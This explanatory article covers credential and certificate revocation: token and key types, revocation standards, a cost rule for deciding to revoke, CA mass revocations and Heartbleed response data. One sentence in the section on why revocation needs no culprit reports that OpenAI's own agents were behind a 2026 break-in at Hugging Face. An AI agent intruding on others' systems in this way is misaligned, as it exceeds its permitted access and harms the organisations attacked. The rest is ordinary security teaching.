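# Revoking credentials, certificates and API keys to contain an intruder nobody has identified

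## What a credential is and what revoking it does

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that the bearer may have access, such as a password, a key, a token, or a certificate together with its private key. A credential's issuer or owner revokes it by making it invalid before it would have expired. Organisations do this routinely, for example when an employee leaves. They also do it after a break-in, because many intruders use someone else's credentials to get in or to move around once inside. Revoking those credentials removes the access they gave, and the defender can do it without knowing who the intruder is.

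### The main kinds

A password is a familiar credential. An email service opens an account to anyone who types the correct password. An API key is a secret string that lets one program use another's service. A shop's website, for example, might send its key to a payment company each time it charges a card. API keys often have no expiry date, so a copied key can stay useful for years.

After a login, a website starts a session and gives the browser a secret to keep, usually in a small file called a cookie, so that the user doesn't have to type a password at every click. This is why a webmail page opened in the morning still works after lunch. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treat the cookie as a short-term secret and not as a login method in its own right. Even so, a thief who copies the cookie can often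 continue the session without learning the password.

An access token is a short-lived pass to a service, and a refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program uses to obtain new access tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a standard for connecting apps to accounts, gives the example of a woman who wants an online printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. Without tokens, she would have to give the printing service her password. The service could then do anything she could on the site, and she could end its access only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other app that used it. With a token, the printing service has its own access, which she can revoke without affecting the other apps.

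A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named site, person or program. Each public key has a matching private key, which the owner keeps secret. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks the bank's certificate, and the bank's server proves that it has the private key. A thief who copies the private key can pose as the bank, but copying the certificate alone is useless because certificates are public. Browsers trust organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) to issue and revoke certificates.

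A signing key is the private key an issuer uses to make tokens or certificates. When office workers log in once and then open their mail, calendar and payslips without logging in again, an identity provider, which logs users in on behalf of many other services, uses its signing key to sign a token for each service. Anyone who steals that key can forge new tokens instead of stealing existing ones. Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government, forged tokens with a Microsoft key in 2023. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the official email accounts of many of the most senior US officials who manage relations with China.

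Revoking a signing key is drastic because everything that depends on it fails too. If a certificate authority's own certificate is revoked, every website certificate the authority signed fails the browser's check, as Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues describe in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*.

### One credential from issue to revocation

For the photo-printing token, the woman is the owner because the access is hers to give. The issuer is a login server that the photo site trusts. The printing service is the holder, and the photo site is the verifier, which checks the credential when someone uses it.

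The printing service sends her to the issuer, where she logs in and approves the request. Her password never reaches the printing service. The issuer gives the printing service an access token and, in many systems, a refresh token. A sample response in Jones and Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (2012), a companion standard, sets the access token's life at one hour. The printing service sends the access token to the photo site with each request, and the photo site checks it and returns the pictures. When the hour is up, the photo site refuses the token, and the printing service sends its refresh token to the issuer to get a new access token.

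Now suppose an intruder copies both tokens from the printing service's computers and can use them as the printing service does. Jones and Hardt call this kind of access token a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it in any way that any other holder can. The photo site serves the intruder because the token is valid.

When the printing service discovers the theft, it asks the issuer to revoke the refresh token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for such requests, requires the issuer to invalidate the token immediately. It also recommends that the issuer, if it can, invalidate every access token that came from the same permission.

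How soon revocation stops the intruder at the photo site depends on the design of the access token. Some tokens only refer to a record that the issuer keeps. The photo site has to check the token with the issuer each time, so the intruder's next request fails. Other tokens are self-contained. They carry the permission and a signature, so the photo site can check them without contacting the issuer. The intruder's token then keeps working until its hour runs out, unless the two servers have an extra channel for passing on revocations.

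### Expiry, suspension and rotation

A credential expires automatically when its time runs out, but someone has to decide to revoke it, and that decision is normally final. NIST, which prefers the word "invalidation", defines revocation as removing the link between the credential and the account.

Suspension is temporary. NIST allows it where the issuer only suspects a compromise, and the issuer should lift it once the rightful user logs in by another method and asks for the credential back. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates*, the rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed on, forbid a CA to list a website certificate as suspended. A CA with doubts about a certificate must either revoke it or leave it in force.

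Rotation means issuing a new credential and retiring the old one. After a theft, the second step is the one that matters, because the intruder can keep using the old credential until it is retired. People do forget that step. After Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in 2014 that could expose websites' private keys, Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of the certificates owners had replaced had not been revoked.

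### Why revocation needs no culprit

Revoking a credential invalidates it no matter who holds it. Certificate authorities announce revocations in a signed and dated file called a certificate revocation list. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) specifies this list in detail. The list identifies each revoked certificate by its serial number and can include a reason for the revocation, but it doesn't have to name a wrongdoer.

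The grounds for revoking a certificate do not depend on who the intruder is. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, a private key is compromised if any unauthorised person has learned it or had access to it. A CA that obtains evidence of this must revoke the certificate within 24 hours, though it may let certificates valid for seven days or less expire instead. Cooper et al. also count suspected compromise as a reason to revoke.

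The police must know whom to arrest, and a bank enforcing sanctions must know whose assets to freeze, but the owner of a stolen key can have it revoked on the day of the theft, even if nobody ever identifies the thief. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already revoked its stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to do so. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised from the answer that its own agents were behind the break-in.

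Because the verifier doesn't distinguish between holders, revoking a credential also locks out the rightful one. The printing service loses its access along with the thief and has to ask the woman for permission again. A software maker that revokes a certificate can disrupt all its customers at once. After malware stole a small amount of credential material from OpenAI in 2026, the company decided to replace the certificates that identify its apps as genuine. Users of its macOS apps had to update before 12 June, when the old certificates were due to be revoked, because unsupported versions might stop working, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*. Even so, NIST judges that leaving a compromised credential in force usually does more harm than cancelling a sound one by mistake.

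Some systems can tell one holder of a credential from another. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a chatbot supplier, and used them against more than 700 organisations. They also tried and failed to use tokens for the customer database of Okta, an identity provider. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) attributes the failure to the company's controls, which include accepting a program's tokens only from known network addresses. A service can also tie a token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Either measure stops a thief without cutting off the owner, but somebody has to set it up before the theft.

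### What it takes to contain an intruder

An intruder may hold dozens of credentials, so revoking one may achieve very little. Revocation contains the intruder only if it covers every credential they hold, the systems that accept those credentials enforce it, and the intruder cannot get back in.

Coverage is the share of the intruder's credentials that the defender has revoked. To contain the intruder, it has to be complete or nearly complete, but the defender doesn't know which credentials the intruder holds. Credentials also produce more credentials. NIST warns that access and refresh tokens can remain valid long after the login session behind them has ended. A person who logs in through an identity provider has one session there and a separate one at each service, and ending one leaves the others running. The session at the identity provider can also open new sessions at other services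 without another login. A defender who only changes a password may therefore miss most of the credentials the intruder is using.

A revocation is enforced when verifiers refuse the credential, which may not happen immediately. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some servers may learn of a revocation before others. For certificates, Cooper et al. put the delay at up to an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the CA publishes its revocation list. A verifier that never consults the list or asks the CA may never refuse the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum rules require CAs to publish revocations but only advise the people and programs relying on certificates to check for them.

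Re-entry is an intruder's return after revocation, through a missed credential, a new one, or a route that needs no credential. New credentials are easy to overlook. Login systems let a logged-in user add another login method, and an intruder posing as that user may be able to do the same. NIST requires the service to notify the user separately when a login method is added, which helps if the user reads the message.

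Even when all three conditions hold in the end, the intruder can use the credential in the meantime. The exposure window measures that interval, from the theft until verifiers refuse the credential:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time for verifiers to comply

Time to comply includes whatever time the issuer needs to process the revocation.

Suppose the intruder copies the printing service's tokens at 02:00 on a Monday. An engineer notices strange downloads 12 hours later, at 14:00. Managers then argue for 3 hours about cutting off customers' orders, and at 17:00 they have the issuer revoke the refresh tokens. The photo site uses self-contained access tokens, so one that the intruder obtained just before 17:00 still works for about another hour. In total, the intruder has access for about 12 + 3 + 1 = 16 hours. Looking up every token with the issuer would have shortened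 this by one hour, and noticing the downloads at 08:00 would have shortened it by six.

For a website's private key, compliance can take far longer than all the earlier steps combined. If detection again takes 12 hours and the decision takes 3, the CA may then take another 24 to revoke the certificate. Verifiers can rely on a signed message from the CA confirming that a certificate is good, and the CA/Browser Forum rules let such a message remain valid for up to ten days. A program with a saved message signed just before the revocation could therefore keep accepting the stolen key for another 240 hours, bringing the total to 279 hours, or almost twelve days.

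### What revocation leaves undone

Revocation stops further use of the credential. It does not recover the photos the intruder copied during those 16 hours or remove software the intruder planted, which may keep running without the credential and offer a way back in. It also does not fix the flaw that let the intruder in, which the intruder may be able to use again to steal the replacement credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists revoking credentials separately from closing the flaw, and from removing the intruder's foothold and rebuilding the affected machines.

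## Deciding to revoke when the holder is unknown

In the photo-printing example, managers argued for three hours before they revoked the stolen tokens. They needed only evidence of exposure, meaning that someone without permission could have copied the tokens. They didn't need to prove who had them or that anyone had misused them. An API key in a public file is exposed as soon as the file goes online, even if the logs contain no unusual activity. A thief may keep a key for months before trying it.

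The CA/Browser Forum rules set a shorter deadline for exposed keys than for misused certificates. A CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its private key is compromised, even if nobody has used the key. If the only evidence is of misuse, the CA should still aim for 24 hours but may take five days. Misuse doesn't imply theft, since a site's own operator can use a valid certificate to run a scam.

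### Weighing misuse against an outage

A simple rule is to revoke when

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that someone misuses the credential if it stays in force, L is the loss that misuse would cause, and C is the cost of the outage, including the work of replacing the credential.

Suppose a shop finds its payment key in a public file. Revoking the key would close the checkout for an afternoon and cost $20,000 (C), while a thief could use the key to take $2 million (L). The threshold is C ÷ L = $20,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 1%, so the shop should revoke the key if it thinks the chance of misuse is above 1%. At 3%, the expected cost of leaving the key active is $60,000, three times the cost of the outage.

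L covers only losses that revocation can still prevent, so it excludes money already stolen. It should include other people's losses, such as those the theft may cause the shop's customers. An owner may be tempted to ignore these because the shop itself bears the losses from the outage, which is one argument for letting outsiders set the deadline.

The same arithmetic applies to deciding whether to wait. If revoking at night would cut the cost of the outage to $2,000, waiting would save $18,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse before nightfall is below $18,000 ÷ $2,000,000, or 0.9%.

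### When the intruder's identity matters

The holder's identity is not a term in the rule, but p and L can both depend on it. A researcher who found the key and reported it will probably not misuse it, and a criminal gang probably will. A spy reading government email causes a different loss from a thief running up a computing bill.

An owner who can't tell these people apart can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a criminal copied the shop's key, and a 60% chance that a criminal who had it would use it. Then p is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, which is still above the threshold. Finding out more is worth a delay only if the answer could change the decision. Proof that only the researcher copied the key would change it, but the shop can usually replace the key faster than it can get that proof.

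Revocation can also warn the intruder. A thief whose key stops working may switch to another stolen credential, copy data faster or delete logs, and some malware destroys files when a stolen token fails. The basic rule assumes that revocation reduces the chance of misuse to zero. If the intruder could still do the same damage by another route, with probability q, the rule becomes

(p − q) × L > C

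With p at 50% and q at 49.5%, revoking the shop's key prevents an expected loss of only $10,000, less than the outage costs. If revoking one credential warns the intruder and provokes them, q can exceed p, and the expected loss rises. A defender who sees signs of a wider break-in may therefore do better to find the other compromised credentials first and revoke them all together. The search has to be short, because the intruder still has access during it. A defender has little reason to wait if a single key has leaked and there is no sign of a break-in.

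### Suspending or restricting a credential instead

A reversible step can cost less than revocation. The shop might limit its payment key to small charges, for instance, and Amazon's cloud service automatically restricts some keys that it finds in public code. Suppose the limit costs the shop $2,000 in lost sales and leaves a thief able to take a tenth of the $2 million. The expected costs are then:

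- doing nothing: p × $2,000,000
- restricting the key: $2,000 + p × $200,000
- revoking it: $20,000

Restriction is cheapest when p is between about 0.1% and 9%. Above 9%, the shop should revoke. Restriction works badly when the intruder wants the permissions that remain. A read-only key, for example, is enough to copy a customer database.

Suspension stops all use, so it causes the same outage as revocation while it lasts. It is useful when the owner can quickly check a report of compromise, because they can restore the credential if the report was false. Restoring a secret is pointless once the owner has confirmed that someone copied it, because the copy still exists. CAs are not allowed to suspend website certificates.

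### Who can revoke, and how quickly

An issuer can revoke a credential without waiting for its owner, as when a platform disables a customer's API key. For website certificates, the CA/Browser Forum rules let the owner or the CA start a revocation. Anyone else, including browser makers and members of the public, can report grounds for revocation to the CA.

Certificate authorities (CAs) must accept reports of certificate problems at any hour. Within 24 hours of receiving a report, they must investigate and send preliminary findings to the certificate's owner and whoever filed the report. If the investigation confirms grounds for revocation, the revocation deadline runs from when the report arrived.

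| Deadline | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The owner asks in writing, or says that they never authorised the certificate. An outsider has the private key, or can easily compute it from the public key. The CA's check that the applicant controlled the domain is unreliable. |
| 5 days, with 24 hours recommended | Someone misused the certificate. It contains wrong information. The owner broke the CA's terms or lost the legal right to the domain name. The CA broke the Forum's rules or its own policy when issuing it. The method that generated the key was flawed. |
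| 7 days | A subordinate CA, which issues certificates under another CA's authority, has lost control of its private key or broken the rules. |

Until 2018 the limit for every website certificate was 24 hours. That year the CA/Browser Forum created the five-day group, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had proposed. The seven-day limit for a subordinate CA's certificate is surprisingly long, since a thief with the CA's key could issue certificates for any number of sites, but revoking the CA's certificate would also break every certificate beneath it.

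### How a stranger proves that a key is compromised

The most direct proof is the private key itself. In *Question re: Change in Revocations Methods*, Let's Encrypt accepts that it would have to revoke a certificate if someone emailed it the key, but asks people not to do so. Emailing a secret risks exposing it further.

A stranger can also prove possession of a private key without sending it. If the stranger uses the key to sign a message such as "this key is compromised", the CA can check the signature with the public key in the certificate and conclude that the sender has the private key. ACME, a protocol that programs use to obtain certificates automatically, lets anyone revoke a certificate without giving a name, by signing the request with that certificate's private key.

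CAs differ in which proofs they promise to accept. Let's Encrypt, for example, may revoke after receiving a signed certificate request by email but doesn't promise to. Since July 2021, a policy listed in Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* has required CAs to publish the methods they accept.

A stranger who asks a CA to revoke a certificate should also state the reason. A commenter on *Issuance of certificates using keys previously reported as compromised*, an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, points out that ACME makes the reason optional. Without one, the CA may not learn that the key is unsafe and could later issue a new certificate for it. The commenter suggests that CAs also refuse to issue certificates for keys whose earlier certificates were revoked without a stated reason.

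### False and malicious requests

Someone who wants to take a rival's site offline can't forge a signature from the site's private key. If they have the key, the CA should revoke the certificate whatever their motive.

An intruder is more likely to succeed by impersonating the owner. The CA must revoke the certificate within 24 hours if the owner asks in writing, even without giving a reason. An intruder who takes over the owner's CA account might therefore be able to take the site down, so that account needs strong login protection.

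The CA has more room for judgement when an accusation comes without technical proof. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, it should consider how serious the alleged problem is, what revocation would break, how many reports it has received and who sent them. A police report of illegal activity should count for more than a shopper's complaint about missing goods. The CA also sends its findings to the owner, who then has a chance to object.

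Issuers can abuse revocation too. In an online discussion of its 2024 mass revocation, DigiCert, a large commercial CA, opposed letting CAs revoke certificates without a reason. It said some CAs had used the threat of revocation to keep customers.

### Two mass revocations caused by CA errors

Revoking many certificates at once multiplies the disruption from the outage. Cloudflare, which runs websites' traffic through its network, did this in 2014 because of the Heartbleed bug. Let's Encrypt in 2020 and DigiCert in 2024 had to revoke certificates in bulk because of their own mistakes, with no sign that anyone had stolen a key.

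On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, discovered that its software had been skipping a required check. A domain's owner can publish a CAA record listing the certificate authorities (CAs) allowed to issue certificates for the domain. CAs had to check this record within the eight hours before issuing a certificate. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), when a certificate covered several names that needed a fresh check, the software checked one name several times and skipped the others. The bug affected about 3 million certificates, 2.6% of those active, and Let's Encrypt had until 5 March to revoke them.

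Let's Encrypt's CAA rechecking bug was unlikely to cause harm. To exploit it, someone would have had to obtain a certificate properly, see the domain's owner forbid further ones, and then use the bug to get another within about a month. In *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug*, jaas asked Mozilla to exempt the CA, but Mozilla replied that it grants no exemptions. A CA that misses the revocation deadline has to decide for itself that revoking would do more harm, and then explain its decision publicly.

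By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%. It chose certificates it believed were no longer used or had been replaced by their owners, and those for domains whose CAA records forbade it to issue them. It left 1,336,893 in force, and its scans found 65% of these in use. Its main argument for not revoking them was that visitors who met an error would look up how to get past it. The top search result for the Firefox error explained how to switch off revocation checks, and Let's Encrypt argued that few people would switch them back on. The certificates lasted only 90 days, so the last of them had expired or been revoked by 29 May.

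The decision rule supports Let's Encrypt's choice not to revoke the roughly 869,000 certificates still in use. If revoking each one had caused even $100 of disruption, the total would have been about $87 million, while the chance of misuse was very small.

DigiCert had less time to revoke, 24 hours, because its mistake concerned domain control. One way to prove control of a domain is to add a random code from the CA to the domain's public records. One version of this method needs an underscore before the code so that it can't match a real web address. DigiCert's system omitted the underscore in about 0.4% of the relevant checks. DigiCert (2024) said the code had at least 150 bits of randomness, or at least 10⁴⁵ possibilities, and called the odds of a match "practically negligible", but the 24-hour limit still applied.

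The error affected 83,267 website certificates and 6,807 customers, according to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. DigiCert warned the customers by email on the evening of 29 July and told them it could allow no delays. Some mistook the email for phishing, and others never saw it. The next day, after operators of critical infrastructure said they couldn't replace their certificates in time, DigiCert offered extensions in exceptional circumstances.

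According to Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, so many customers then claimed to be exceptional that staff couldn't sort the claims, and DigiCert gave everyone who still needed time until 3 August. It revoked all the website certificates that day, five days after the warning. The team that decides which CAs Google's Chrome browser trusts had told DigiCert that it couldn't grant exceptions, but later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties.

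DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Critics in the same discussion also blamed DigiCert, because the warning came more than 20 hours after its first incident report and DigiCert started the 24-hour clock only then. One critic argued that revoking immediately, before telling anyone, would have avoided the whole affair. It would also have taken down every site still using one of the certificates.

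### The court order against DigiCert

One customer, the US health-benefits company Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary restraining order on 30 July that barred DigiCert from revoking its certificates. Courts can grant such orders in an emergency without hearing the other side.

CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a slide presentation, describes the dispute. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, that a seven-day delay would do DigiCert no harm, and that DigiCert had broken a contract to supply valid certificates. According to the slides, however, the court hadn't seen all the contract documents, and the Forum's rules require customers to accept a CA's right to revoke immediately. The slides also suggest that the industry needs to explain to courts how revocation protects the public. In terms of the decision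 rule, Alegeus had presented C to the judge in detail, but nobody had made the case for p × L.

The two companies settled within days, so the order had little effect on the final date. The slides nevertheless call such orders "an existential threat", because other customers could use them to avoid revocation. The slides also propose requiring CAs to contest the orders and publishing the names of companies that seek them.

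### Larger revocations since 2025

In 2025 a typing error in a policy document left Microsoft facing the revocation of about 75 million certificates that were still valid, roughly 900 times as many as in DigiCert's case. The document wrongly said that the certificates lacked a feature they had always had, so they broke Microsoft's own policy. One commenter compared revoking them to recalling washing machines over a typo in the manual.

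Microsoft PKI Services, the company's CA, missed the five-day deadline. It calculated that revoking everything at once would produce revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes. Some programs couldn't process lists that long and might reject valid certificates, so Microsoft revoked in batches. By late August 2025 it had revoked 7.6 million certificates, and another 36.9 million had expired before being revoked.

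SSL.com, another CA, met a 24-hour revocation deadline in April 2026. Its software had checked domains from remote locations but skipped the required check from the CA's own location. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA - Open MPIC Issues and Impacted CAs*, reports that SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates, about 20 times DigiCert's total in a fifth of the time. Automation probably explains much of the difference. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) states that the problem affected only certificates issued through ACME, a protocol that lets customers' software replace certificates without human help. Neither source gives the number of sites that went down.

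Universities had to replace certificates twice in July 2026. HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, had issued certificates with a permission that its own policy didn't allow. *Urgent revocation of Harica SSL certificates* (2026) gave administrators at RWTH Aachen, a German university, until 20 July to replace a month's worth. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), from the Czech academic network CESNET, then announced that HARICA would revoke nearly four months' worth on 25 July, including the replacements administrators had just installed.

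### Preparing for the next one

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires certificate authorities (CAs) to plan for mass revocation. CAs voted for it 29 to 0, with one abstention. Each CA's plan must set a measurable trigger, keep customers' contact details current and assign responsibilities. Since December 2025, CAs have also had to declare publicly that they have a plan and test it every year. The tests must not revoke live certificates, so they can't show how many customers would be ready for a real mass revocation.

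For a 2026 drill, Let's Encrypt (2026) invented a rule violation and prepared to revoke the "affected" certificates on a test system. It also planned to signal customers' software to renew immediately. After the 2020 incident, Let's Encrypt had promised to develop such a signal, and DigiCert promised to adopt it after 2024. The signal lowers C, because a site that already has its new certificate loses nothing when the CA revokes the old one.

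People still disagree about whether harmless errors should carry the same deadlines as dangerous ones. The argument for strict deadlines is that a CA shouldn't judge how serious its own mistakes are, especially when delay pleases its customers. Chrome decided in 2024 to stop trusting Entrust, another CA, after a series of failures. Many of them were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Mozilla wanted to keep the deadlines, according to Wilson's *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (2024). It accepted some exceptional delays as a practical necessity but wanted to end them eventually.

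In March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum discussed a narrower change that would let CAs name parts of their own policies that are stricter than the Forum's rules. Breaches of those parts would carry a longer revocation deadline or need no revocation. That might spare customers another double replacement like July's, if the CA had named the part that was breached. It wouldn't have helped DigiCert, whose missing underscore broke the Forum's own rules. Mozilla (2026) has also proposed separating security-related revocations from administrative ones, but it puts failed domain checks in the same class as stolen keys.

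## Replacing and revoking certificates after Heartbleed

In April 2014 the owners of more than 500,000 website certificates learned that the Heartbleed bug had exposed their private keys to theft, in some cases for two years. A theft left no entry in the server's logs, so owners had to decide whether to revoke their certificates without knowing if anyone had taken the keys. Certificates and revocation lists are public, so researchers could track what the owners did.

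### The bug and the work it created

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that many web servers use to encrypt connections. A feature called the heartbeat let a visitor's computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, along with its length, for the server to repeat. Versions of OpenSSL released from March 2012 didn't compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory. The attacker couldn't choose which part of the memory to read, but could repeat the request as often as they liked.

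At first it was unclear whether Heartbleed could expose a server's private key. Cloudflare attacked its own test server and did not find the key. It then put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try, and someone had the key nine hours later. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* estimates that a dedicated attacker could have taken a key from a vulnerable server within two hours.

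Owners therefore had three things to do:

- patch OpenSSL, so that the server stopped leaking
- replace the certificate with one for a new private key
- revoke the old certificate, so that a thief could no longer use the old key to pose as the site

Patching a server does not secure a private key that has already leaked. Issuing a new certificate for the same key does not help either, because the thief still has the key.

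Evidence published later suggests that widespread theft before the disclosure on 7 April was unlikely, but owners didn't have it when they had to decide how to respond. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reports no attempt to use the bug before that date in stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server. The first attack found came about 21 hours after the announcement. However, the recordings covered only some months of the two years before disclosure, and data from a few networks can't rule out a theft aimed at one particular site.

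### What owners did in the first three weeks

Zhang and colleagues used 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to the end of April 2014. They kept the 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular websites. They also identified servers that had been vulnerable before their owners patched them. These servers usually still supported heartbeats but lacked another optional feature, a combination that pointed to the affected generation of OpenSSL. They tested this method on 8,651 servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable on 9 April, and it identified 98.1% of them.

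Researchers counted 107,712 vulnerable certificates, which were those in use before Heartbleed was disclosed, still unexpired on 30 April, and found on at least one vulnerable server. Three weeks after the disclosure, owners had replaced only 28,652 of them (less than 27%) and revoked less than 13%.

Many owners who replaced their certificates didn't revoke the old ones. Zhang and colleagues counted 36,781 certificates that owners had probably replaced because of Heartbleed, leaving out certificates that were close to expiry and sites that changed certificates often anyway. (The total is higher than 28,652 because it includes sites that the scans hadn't marked as vulnerable.) Owners had revoked only 14,726 of the old certificates, or 40%. A fifth of the unrevoked ones were due to remain valid for at least two more years, and some would last until 2020.

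Some owners also reused the exposed key in the new certificate. Zhang and colleagues report a share of 4.1% and a count of 912, but 912 is only 2.5% of 36,781, so the percentage seems to be based on a different total. Reusing keys was normal before Heartbleed, when up to 53% of replacement certificates kept the old key, partly because administrators sent the CA the same request file each time. An owner who reuses a key after a theft may wrongly believe that the new certificate is safe.

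Durumeric and colleagues found a similar pattern that spring, though they started scanning two days after the disclosure and so missed the sites that patched fastest. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched within about a month, but only 10.1% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 19% revoked the old certificate and 14% kept the old key. Only about 2% of these slower sites (19% of 10.1%) therefore both replaced and revoked their certificates.

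The internet-monitoring company Netcraft reported in *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* that nearly 57% of affected sites had neither replaced nor revoked their certificates. A further 21% had a new certificate with a new key but had not revoked the old certificate, and 7% had reused the old key. At most about 15% could therefore have changed their key, replaced their certificate and revoked the old one.

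### Why so few revoked

Infrequent updates to CAs' revocation lists do not seem to explain the delay. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the lists and found that 95% were less than a day old, so CAs could have announced new revocations daily.

The number of sites revoking certificates each day rose as much as 40-fold after the disclosure, but it dropped on 13, 20 and 27 April, all at weekends. These drops also suggest that revocation depended on people being at work, whereas an attacker can use a stolen key on any day. Either the sites or the CAs could hold up a revocation, so the data don't show whose staff were away.

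Zhang and colleagues also asked administrators what they had done, and seven replied. The few who had both replaced and revoked their certificates did so within 48 hours. Others said their servers held nothing sensitive, or that the certificate was only for internal use. Some thought they were safe because they had patched soon after the announcement, but the bug had already been there for two years. Seven replies are too few to show how common each reason was, but they suggest that many administrators saw Heartbleed as a software fault to repair and gave little thought to the keys.

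Cost may have deterred a few site operators. Netcraft (2014) calculated that new certificates for every affected site would cost more than $100 million at list prices, though most CAs let customers replace and revoke certificates for free. Durumeric and colleagues report that StartCom, which issued free certificates, kept charging for revocation even after Heartbleed.

There was also a more reasonable excuse for not revoking. *Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, a summary by Dumitraș, one of Zhang's co-authors, notes that an attacker might block a browser from checking for revocation, and that many browsers would then accept the certificate anyway. An owner who knew this would expect less benefit from revoking. This doesn't explain why others took the trouble to replace a certificate but kept the exposed key.

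### A curve for the unrevoked share

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that remained unrevoked x days after the disclosure:

unrevoked share = 0.179e^(−0.073x) + 0.830

The 0.830 is the share of certificates that would never be revoked if the pattern continued. The rest shrinks by about 7% a day, so it halves every 9.5 days. For day 21, the exponent is −0.073 × 21 = −1.533, and e^(−1.533) is about 0.216. The share not yet revoked is then 0.179 × 0.216 + 0.830 = 0.869, or about 87%.

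| Days since disclosure | Unrevoked share on the curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.9% |
| 7 | 93.7% |
| 14 | 89.4% |
| 21 | 86.9% |
| 60 | 83.2% |

The curve is only approximate, as its impossible value for day 0 shows, but its shape indicates that most of the owners who were going to revoke did so quickly. Waiting longer would have added few more. The pattern was similar for certificates where a CA had checked the owner's identity more thoroughly. Their owners revoked faster at first, but the others caught up within ten days.

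The floor of 83% is a guess, because the data stop after three weeks. Sixteen weeks after the disclosure, 86% of the certificates were still unrevoked. A smooth curve also can't predict a decision by one large organisation, or news that frightens owners into acting. GoDaddy, then the largest CA, revoked 243,823 certificates in bursts over the three months after Heartbleed, according to Durumeric and colleagues. After an OpenSSL flaw in 2002, a second wave of patching began when a worm, a program that spreads by itself, started to exploit the flaw. The curve also describes owners' response to one famous bug, so its numbers may not fit a less publicised incident.

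### Cloudflare's mass revocation

Cloudflare managed certificates for a great many customers, so it could replace and revoke those certificates for them. It began replacing them on 11 April, the day it launched its public challenge. On 16 April, nine days after the disclosure, it finished and revoked all the old ones together. Customers who had supplied their own certificates still had to replace and revoke them.

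Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) explains that the company didn't revoke all its certificates as soon as it heard of the bug because mass revocation is expensive for whoever publishes the revocation list. Most of the certificates came from GlobalSign, a commercial CA, and revoking them increased its list from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Browsers had to download the longer list, which added about 40 gigabits per second of internet traffic.

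At a typical price of $10 a month for each megabit per second, the extra traffic would cost 40,000 × $10 = $400,000 a month. Using Amazon's published prices, Cloudflare estimated about $950,000. GlobalSign paid neither sum, because Cloudflare already distributed its lists and carried the extra load for free. Cloudflare sells this kind of service and ended the post by offering it to other CAs, so it had some interest in stressing the expense. The growth of the list is easier to verify, and it shows that part of the burden of a mass revocation falls on people who had no say in it.

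Counts of the revoked certificates differ widely. Zhang and colleagues saw 19,384 on 16 April, but they looked only at popular websites. Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014) reports that a single GlobalSign list had almost 134,000 entries. The larger number is consistent with the list's size of 4.7 megabytes, which works out to about 35 bytes per entry, roughly enough for a serial number and a date.

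### The Debian keys of 2008

Six years before Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw had definitely exposed private keys. In 2006 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, edited their copy of OpenSSL to stop a testing tool from issuing warnings, and accidentally removed almost all the randomness from the keys it generated. Debian announced the problem on 13 May 2008, as Schneier recounts in *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*. Only a few hundred thousand different keys were possible, so an attacker could generate them all within days and find the one that matched a site's certificate without breaking into the site.

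In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) checked more than 50,000 web servers every day for almost six months, starting four days after the 2008 Debian OpenSSL flaw was announced. They found weak keys on 751 servers, and about 30% of these still had them at the end. Owners replaced the keys at a slow, fairly steady rate, without the early rush of fixes that usually follows a software flaw. Yilek and colleagues suggest that much of this is because many owners waited until their certificates expired.

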